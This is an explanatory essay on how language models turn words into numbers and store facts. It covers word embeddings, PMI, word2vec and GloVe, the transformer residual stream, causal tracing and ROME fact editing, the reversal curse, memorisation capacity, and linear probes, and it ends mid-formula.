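# Learned numerical representations in language models as a link between human and machine knowledge

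## How does a language model turn words into numbers?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots run on such programs. Internally, the program works only with numbers. It turns each word it receives into a list of numbers, does arithmetic on the lists, and converts the result into probabilities for the next word. The numbers are set by training, not by hand, through a very long series of guesses and corrections on a very large amount of text. Whatever the model has learned about Paris, past tenses or tax law is stored somewhere in these numbers.

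Similar words get similar lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists for "Spain" and "Madrid" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "France" and "Paris". This structure matters outside engineering because it looks a lot like something people know, in a form they can measure. People disagree about whether the numbers mean anything, and knowing how the numbers are produced makes that disagreement much easier to follow.

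### Words as vectors

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. On graph paper, one can draw the vector (3, 4) as the point three steps right and four steps up from the corner of the sheet, or as an arrow from the corner to that point. By the Pythagorean theorem, the arrow is 5 steps long. Nobody can draw a vector with 300 entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A vector that stands for a word or a longer text is called an embedding.

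To compare two vectors, start with the dot product: multiply the first entries together, then the second entries, and so on, and add up the results. For (3, 4) and (2, 1) that gives 6 + 4 = 10. The dot product is large when two long arrows point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both arrows:

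cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction.

The usual explanation of where a word's numbers come from goes back to the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The American linguist Zellig Harris set it out in 1954, and J. R. Firth popularised it in Britain in the same decade with a remark about knowing a word by the company it keeps. A reader who has never seen the word "oolong" but finds it near "cup", "leaves" and "steep" will probably guess that it is a kind of tea.

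The idea is easy to try out. Suppose someone goes through a small pile of text and counts how often each of four words stands within a few words of "cup", "morning" and "road" (the counts here are invented):

| | cup | morning | road | length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| tea | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| truck | 0 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| van | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The three counts in each row form a vector. For coffee and tea, the dot product is 8 × 3 + 6 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 48, the lengths are 10 and 5, and the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96. Truck and van get 63/65 = 0.97, while coffee and truck get 30/130 = 0.23. Counting neighbouring words has separated the drinks from the vehicles without using any definition of a drink. Dividing by length corrects for how often each word appears. Without it, coffee and truck would score 30 and tea with itself only 25, because coffee and truck are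 more common in this text.

One result is off, though. Tea and van come out at 12/25 = 0.48, which seems high, and all of it comes from "morning", a word that stands near everything. A better table would record how much more often two words meet than they would by chance. That quantity is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks brought into the study of language in 1989:

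PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) × N / (n(w) × n(c)) ]

Here n(w, c) is the number of times the word w and the context word c occur together, n(w) and n(c) are the totals for the row and the column, and N is the total for the whole table, 45. For coffee and cup, the fraction is 8 × 45 / (14 × 11), or about 2.3, and its logarithm is 0.85. For coffee and morning, the fraction is barely above 1 and its logarithm is 0.07, so "morning" now has almost no weight. For truck and morning, the value is −0.31 because the two words occur together less often than they would by chance.

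### Vectors learned by prediction

A real vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of words, and a full table of that size is unwieldy. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google, 2013) introduced a method, later known as word2vec, that doesn't build the table. One version predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. All of these vectors start as random numbers.

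Done properly, each prediction would involve a score for every word in the vocabulary, which is far too slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with a cheaper exercise, negative sampling. The program runs through the text, and when it comes across "cup" near "coffee" it takes the dot product x of the two vectors and converts it into a probability that the pair is genuine:

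σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

It then adjusts both vectors slightly to raise x. It also draws k words at random, treats them as fake neighbours of "coffee", and adjusts the vectors to lower x for those. For large collections of text, a k between 2 and 5 is enough. Then it moves on to the next word. A single machine could process more than 100 billion words a day this way. The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" end up close together because both were adjusted to fit the same neighbours.

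This doesn't look like counting. But Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that it very nearly is. Their argument amounts to asking where the pulls and pushes on one pair of words balance. Genuine meetings pull x up with a total force of n(w, c) × σ(−x). Random draws push it down with k × n(w) × n(c) / N × σ(x). Set the two equal, use the fact that σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, and out comes

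w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector equals the PMI of the pair minus a constant. In linear algebra terms, word2vec factorises the table of these values into two narrower tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose dot products give the entries of the original table.

The match is exact only if the vectors have enough entries to fit every pair independently, and in practice they don't. Levy and Goldberg used English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 terms, which gives a PMI table of about 36 billion cells. Vectors with 500 entries have to reproduce that table from about 190 million numbers, so they can only approximate it. Training gives priority to the frequent pairs and tolerates larger errors on the rare ones. This compression may even be useful. A vector is too short to record all of a word's neighbours separately,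 so similar words end up sharing a representation, and Levy and Goldberg thought that short vectors arguably generalise better as a result.

### King, queen and the analogy tests

Word2vec became famous for the arithmetic its word vectors allow. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such analogy questions, some about grammar (big is to biggest as small is to what?) and some about the world (France is to Paris as Germany is to what?).

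*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) offers a decent explanation of why subtracting word vectors works. It introduced a rival method that fits vectors directly to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. In a collection of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about a twelfth as probable. The ratio was 1.36 for "water" and 0.96 for "fashion", so neither word helps to distinguish ice from steam. If dot products between word vectors and context vectors represent logarithms of probabilities, then the difference between two word vectors represents the logarithms of these ratios. If, for every context word, the ratio between "king" and "queen" equals the ratio between "man" and "woman", then king − queen and man − woman are the same vector, which rearranges to king − man + woman = queen.

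*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model to explain this regularity in ordinary text. In the model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or not, royal or not, plural or not), and each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. Because the effects are independent, they multiply in the probabilities, so they add in the logarithms of those probabilities and therefore in the vectors. The model also accounts for an odd earlier finding that the analogies survive when researchers delete from the text every co-occurrence of the pairs in question, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The difference between the sexes also affects how often these words appear near thousands of others, which is enough to preserve the analogy.

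GloVe's score on analogy questions depends heavily on the test. It scored 75 per cent on an early test of 19,544 questions, and for a while people took this as evidence that word vectors capture relations in general. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, then introduced a broader test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. When they trained GloVe on 5 billion words, it scored 80.4 per cent on the earlier test and 28.5 per cent on BATS.

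The old test made the method look better than it was, because well over half of its questions about the world concerned one relation, between a country and its capital, which is among the easiest. Gladkova and colleagues also built a second model, directly from PMI counts, and its accuracy varied widely between relations. Its best version got 77 per cent on capitals and 71 on regular plurals, but only 25 on male and female pairs like actor and actress, 16 on synonyms like sofa and couch, 3 on parts and wholes like car and engine, and 0 on animals and their shelters. A typical mistake was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes". These results rule out the idea that relations in general are fixed steps in the space. But a low score doesn't prove that a relation is missing from the vectors, since they may encode it in a form that subtraction can't recover.

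Even the good scores lean on a rule that few people outside the field know about: the program may not answer with any of the words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, lifted the rule, and accuracy on the old test fell from 74 per cent to 21. Without it, man is to king as woman is to king. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" usually moves the point so little that the nearest word is still the one it started from, and "queen" wins only because the code has struck "king" off the list. The same rule spoiled a popular demonstration of prejudice in word vectors. Asked to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to", the standard code returned "gynecologist", but it had no way to return "doctor", which is what came out once Nissim and colleagues allowed it. (They think that word vectors do carry human biases, and that analogies are a bad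 way to show it.)

Word2vec is more than a decade old, and nobody builds a chatbot out of it, but it still matters because the statistics behind it also shape newer models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines the names of the months. How often two months occur together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. From this alone, the mathematics of the PMI table predicts that the twelve vectors should lie on a closed loop. They do, both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

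### One token through a transformer

Word2vec and GloVe give each spelling only one vector, however much text they are trained on. The present and past tenses of "read" therefore share a vector, as Nissim and colleagues point out, and so do the bank that lends money and the bank of a river. Modern language models avoid this problem by using the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. To see how it works, we can follow the last word of "They fished from the bank" through a transformer.

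The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table called the embedding matrix holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the program copies the row for "bank". This step is a simple lookup, as in word2vec.

The row then becomes the opening balance of a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this way of looking at it. At each token position there is one vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the transformer reads from it and adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the passage through one layer as a simple sum:

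new state = old state + attention + feed-forward

Attention carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. To update the vector at "bank", a head multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a query. It computes a key and a value in the same way from the vector at each position up to and including "bank". The dot product of the query with each key determines how much weight that position gets, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the stream at "bank". If the query at "bank" matches the key at "fished", much of the information added at "bank" comes from "fished".

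The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector into a longer one, sets the negative entries to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a course text, this widening and narrowing lets the network learn complicated, non-linear transformations of the information attention has brought in. The next layer does the same with different numbers. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, has 96 layers.

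The unembedding, a final matrix applied after the last layer, has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the state at "bank". The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the only possible tokens were "of", "until" and "loan", with scores of 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be 72, 27 and 1 per cent. The program draws the next token from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. To write more, it adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process.

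Suppose the sentence is instead "They borrowed from the bank". The lookup gives the same row for "bank", because the token is the same. But the heads at "bank" now draw on "borrowed" instead of "fished", so they add something different to the stream. The feed-forward layer then gets a different input and gives a different output, and the difference can grow from layer to layer. The same spelling can therefore have a different vector in each text it appears in.

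Attention heads read only the current position and earlier ones, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. The vectors at "bank" are therefore identical in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was insolvent", and the two sentences' vectors differ only at the last word. Anyone studying how a model represents the bank in a sentence has to choose a position as well as a layer.

### Weights and activations, reading and writing

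The numbers described so far are of two kinds, weights and activations. The weights are the embedding matrix, the matrices in the attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the unembedding. They too start out random. During training, the program compares its probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts all the weights slightly so that this token would have been more probable. This is the word2vec procedure on a far larger scale. After training, the weights are the same for every text the model processes. An activation is a vector that the model computes while it processes a particular text, such as the state of the residual stream at "bank" after layer 20. If a model can produce the fact that Paris is the capital of France when nothing in the text supplies it, that fact must be in the weights. Information specific to one text, such as the fact that the bank it mentions has a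 river next to it, can only be in the activations.

A linear probe, one of researchers' two basic tools for working with activations, is a simple classifier that reads a property off them. For example, researchers collect the activations at "bank" from a few thousand sentences, label each sentence "river" or "money", and have a program find the weighted sum of the entries that best separates the two groups. If the same sum also separates sentences that weren't used to find it, the activations contain information about which meaning is intended, though the model may not use it.

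Steering is the way to check that, by changing the activations the probe reads. For instance, one can subtract the average "money" activation from the average "river" activation, add the resulting vector to the stream as the model processes a sentence about a loan, and see whether the continuation shifts towards water. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats success with a probe and success with steering as separate claims about a concept. Both tools work best if a concept corresponds to a direction among the activations, but the survey warns against assuming this, because a result for one concept at one layer of one model may not hold for other concepts, layers or models.

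## Where does a model keep facts, and how many can it keep?

Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", which it can only have got from its weights. A database would store this fact as a row with "Space Needle", "location" and "Seattle" in separate cells. A user could find the row, change it, look it up by landmark or by city, and count the rows in the database. Researchers have tried to do each of these things with language models, and none of them works in quite the same way.

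### Feed-forward layers as memories

The search for the row began in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the widening and narrowing in these layers as a lookup. Each entry of the widened vector has a key, k, which belongs to the first matrix, and a value, v, which belongs to the second. With constants left out, the layer computes

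FF(x) = max(0, x · k₁) v₁ + max(0, x · k₂) v₂ + …

where x is the incoming vector. The dot product x · k₁ measures how well x matches the key k₁. Suppose it comes to 3, the match with k₂ is 0.5, and all the other matches are negative. The layer then adds 3v₁ + 0.5v₂ to the residual stream. This only rewrites the layer's arithmetic, so it can't be wrong. Whether the keys and values correspond to anything a person would recognise is an empirical matter.

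Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 sentence openings that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. To read the values, the researchers multiplied them by the unembedding, as if each value were the model's final state. In the upper layers, the value's top-scoring token matched the word that followed the key's best-matching opening up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero.

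These memories are patterns of text, some of them very broad, rather than facts about the Space Needle. A feed-forward layer returns a weighted sum of several hundred values, unlike a database query, which returns the row that matches. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any of its individual values.

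The key–value reading has nevertheless lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these units with sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It finds the units nearly as interpretable, so training a sparse autoencoder improves interpretability less than one might expect.

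### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for individual facts with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run records every activation. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the input no longer clearly identifies the building. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report that this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores one of the clean activations. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the model needed.

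Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 in the middle of the network, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring a feed-forward layer's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's contribution recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle feed-forward layers add what the model has memorised about the Space Needle to the stream at the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

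The end of the name is a sensible place for a lookup. The model receives "Needle" as two tokens, "Need" and "le", and attention heads can't use later tokens, so "le" is the first position where the whole name is available. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether the vector at such a position stands for the whole name. They took the vector from one layer, gave it back to the same model without any text, and trained one extra vector to prompt the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly. With random three-token sequences instead of names, the same procedure reached 9 per cent, so the models seem to treat names as units. But when one of the models could also see the original sentence, its score rose from 64 to 93 per cent. Much of the spelling is evidently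 not in the vector, and the model copies it from the text when needed. The middle layers gave the best results, as in causal tracing. How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than its length, and the models built less usable vectors for rare names.

Meng and colleagues then tried to move the Space Needle to Paris. They treated the second matrix of one middle feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v, and replaced it with a new matrix W′:

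W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

k is the key for the Space Needle, the long vector that reaches W at "le", averaged over 50 random openings placed before the name. The vector v is the output that would make the model answer "Paris". A program finds v by adjusting it gradually, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". C is a table of which keys tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, C⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

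The matrix currently returns Wk for the Space Needle, so the correction needed is v − Wk. When W′ is multiplied by k, the fraction cancels, leaving Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For another subject's key j, the output shifts by the same correction times (C⁻¹k · j) / (C⁻¹k · k). That ratio is close to zero when the two keys have little in common, and C⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions that many keys share. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) because the added matrix is a single column times a single row, and so has rank one.

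Meng and colleagues used this method to insert 7,500 false statements into GPT-2, one at a time, and it worked rather well. The false answer became more probable than the true one practically every time, and on 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. On questions about similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edits. Ordinary further training on each statement scored 87.9 per cent on the reworded prompts, but only 40.4 per cent on the similar subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote unprompted that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

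ROME slightly changes nearly all of the ten million or so numbers in W to edit one fact, whereas changing a location stored in a database overwrites one cell. The other facts in W remain intact only because their keys overlap little with the edited fact's key.

### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

In tests on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a method for locating facts, did not identify the best layers for editing them. Tracing placed many of the facts far from layer 6, the usual editing site, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still rewrote these facts at layer 6 with an average score of 99 per cent. Facts with a strong trace at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7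 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

An edit can write "Paris" into a layer where tracing finds little sign of "Seattle". Every layer adds to the same running total, so a large enough addition at layer 6 can probably outweigh whatever the other layers contribute about Seattle without removing any of it. The result still undercuts the best argument for the storage account, because ROME's success had seemed to confirm that the facts were in the layers it edits.

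Much of the dispute over whether facts have a location comes from using "location" for three different findings: that a probe can read a fact off a few activations (probing), that interfering with a few activations changes the answer (tracing), and that changing a few weights replaces the fact (editing). Each needs its own evidence, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and an edit can succeed far from where tracing finds the strongest effect. Researchers have compared tracing with editing, but have done much less to compare either with probing, and as of August 2026 nobody had carefully measured all three on the same facts. Unlike the address of a row in a database, the result also depends on how one describes the model and asks the question. Information spread over thousands of neurons may be compact in other coordinates, and two wordings of one fact can lead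 to different neurons.

Editing one fact also tends to leave related facts unchanged. If the Space Needle is in Paris, then it is in France and tickets are priced in euros. A database that lists each city's country and currency separately gets this right automatically. RippleEdits and MQuAKE, two sets of test questions from 2023, check such consequences, and a model can answer correctly about the edited fact but wrongly about what follows from it. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can write thousands of facts at once, but editing a model repeatedly can damage its other knowledge and its general abilities. Meng and colleagues also pointed out that when their method edits "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", it leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits.

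### The reversal curse

Models also learn facts in only one direction from ordinary training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time. For facts whose training text put the name first, it was right 50 per cent of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

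"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar asymmetry in what GPT-4 had learned about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given those parents, it could name the child 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to be cautious about private individuals. GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the curse affects facts stored in the weights but not facts in the activations.

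The reversal curse is roughly what one would expect if models store facts as key–value pairs. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that the vector for A retrieves B, but not so that the vector for B retrieves A. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts remain rare however much text one collects. To address it, they trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order.

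*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined whether a model that has overcome the reversal curse holds one fact or two. It tested Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, and the much older BERT. Gemma still scored near zero on reversed facts after next-word training. When the models were trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, Gemma reached 45 per cent and BERT 86 per cent on reversed facts about invented celebrities. Both fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

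The activation vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. For Gemma, a linear probe also couldn't tell whether the step from one vector to another led to the fact's reverse or to an unrelated fact. The fact and its reverse therefore look like separate entries, although they could be linked in a more complicated way that a linear probe would miss.

Stronger models show a milder form of this asymmetry. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete when it saw the original passage, it answered 82.9 per cent of questions asked in the direction of the text and 74 per cent of those asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, and for nine of them they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have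 the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this, because the question shows the model the answer and so lets it check each option in the forward direction. A model that has learned only where Oasis played its first gig can still pick "Oasis" from a list when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. The result is therefore compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, whereas in a database one row answers both questions.

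### Bits per parameter

Counting facts as different as birthdays and capital cities requires a common unit, usually the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Specifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people and trained models on them from scratch. Each person had one of 67,200 birth dates (16 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6 bits), 300 universities (8.2 bits), 100 subjects of study (6.6 bits) and 263 employers (8 bits). These facts total about 47 bits per person, not counting the name and pronoun. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated the minimum number of bits a model would need to recall the facts as accurately as it did, and divided that by its number of parameters. They got about 2 bits per parameter across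 models of many sizes and shapes.

Storing 2 bits per parameter took 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wordings. With 100 exposures, models stored 1 bit per parameter. Models without any feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can evidently store facts too. Unlike a database, the models had less capacity for useful facts when they were also given useless text. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, that capacity fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, similar to the name of the website it came from, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

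Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens. A random string has no pattern, so a model can only predict it better than chance by having memorised it, and the improvement can be measured in bits:

bits memorised = bits in the string − log₂ (1 / probability the model gives the string)

Suppose each token is picked at random from 2,048 options, so it takes 11 bits to specify. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the model has memorised the other 10. Morris and colleagues trained models on more and more of these random strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many binary digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

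For a model with seven billion parameters, the sums come out as follows:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes) |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits (0.9 gigabytes) |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits (3.15 gigabytes) |

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter are better seen as answers to different questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models, instead describes the first as a refinement of the second. Morris and colleagues measured how much arbitrary material the weights can hold if the model only has to reproduce it. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had seen in many wordings in training and could use to answer questions after a little further training. Their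 count leaves out the capacity the model uses to learn the English sentences around the facts. One would expect both differences to make their figure lower.

Fourteen billion bits could hold the facts about roughly 300 million of the invented people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, based on a rough estimate of how much knowledge 20 billion words contain. A real model will store much less, because many facts appear in its training data far fewer than 1,000 times and are mixed with a lot of junk. The models in both experiments were also small by current standards.

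The figures rule out a model keeping its full training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. After that, they stored less about particular passages and more about patterns that many passages share, whereas a full database would reject new rows and keep the old ones unchanged.

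### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

All of this makes it hard to tell from a wrong answer whether the model lacks the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one by hand if it hadn't come up. They then paired each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the model ranked the right one higher.

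One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Google's Gemma 2 was to write them put "BMW" far ahead and ordered 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. Asking the model to judge whether each answer was true ordered 5 correctly. A linear probe on its activations ordered all 8 correctly, even though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

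On average, the probe's ranking score was 40 per cent higher than the best score from the model's outputs, though the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Meta's Llama 3. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues had trained the probe on other questions, so it can't have learned the answers in training. The sceptical reading is that recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and that the probe shows only what the activations contain once somebody has put the right answer into the text, though even that is more than the model's outputs revealed.

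Larger models have the same problem. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models of early 2026, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall between 26 and 34 per cent when they had to answer straight away.

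Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but needs four to count as known. Comparing common and rare facts is more informative, because the same thresholds apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited. The model had therefore encoded most rare facts but often couldn't recall them from a plain question. Increasing model size alone doesn't solve this. In the Gemma 3 family, going from one billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that a model hadn't encoded from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share it had encoded but couldn't recall grew.

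Models recall more facts when they think, meaning that they write out intermediate text before answering. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they hadn't encoded. It also cut GPT-5's gap on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. These questions need no chain of reasoning, so something else must explain the gain. Calderon and colleagues ruled out more varied guesses as the explanation, because the answers became more consistent. They think the intermediate text helps the model find what it has stored. That would make sense if each word the model writes changes the activations at later positions, and therefore which keys the next lookup can match.

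## Are concepts directions in the space of activations?

The probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" computed a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, which measures how far the activation extends along one direction. Steering moves an activation along a direction by adding a vector to it. Both tools are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that researchers try to find in activations, such as being in French or mentioning a bridge.

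Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also found that the phrase doesn't mean the same thing in all of these papers.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

The strong version of the hypothesis covers all the features a model uses, so one counterexample refutes it, and several exist. The weak version covers only some features, which makes it almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample. Lee and colleagues prefer to test one feature at a time, after fixing the model, the layer, the set of texts and the acceptable probe error. The result can also depend on how the feature is described. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes were poor at telling black discs from white but almost perfect at telling the current player's discs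 from the opponent's.

The causal version comes from Kiho Park and colleagues, who start from pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". They ask whether the differences between the words in each pair share a direction (the subspace sense), whether a linear probe can read the concept off an activation (measurement), and whether adding a vector can change the concept in the output (intervention). In a model's ordinary coordinates, the directions found in these three ways need not be the same.

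Suppose the unembedding vectors had only two entries, the step from "king" to "queen" was (1, 0), and the step from "king" to "kings" was (1, 1). A word's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the last activation, so the dot product of (1, 0) with that activation is how much higher "queen" scores than "king". This makes (1, 0) a probe for gender. But it is a bad steering vector, because adding it to the activation also raises the score of "kings" relative to "king" by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Changing gender without changing number requires a vector whose dot product with (1, 1) is zero, such as (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the probe.

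Now replace every unembedding vector (a, b) with (a − b, b), and every activation (p, q) with (p, p + q). The dot product of the two is still ap + bq, so the model's predictions stay exactly the same. But the gender step is still (1, 0), the number step has become (0, 1), and the steering vector has become (1, 0) as well. One arrow now does both jobs, and gender is perpendicular to number. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives the general form:

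g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ λ(x)

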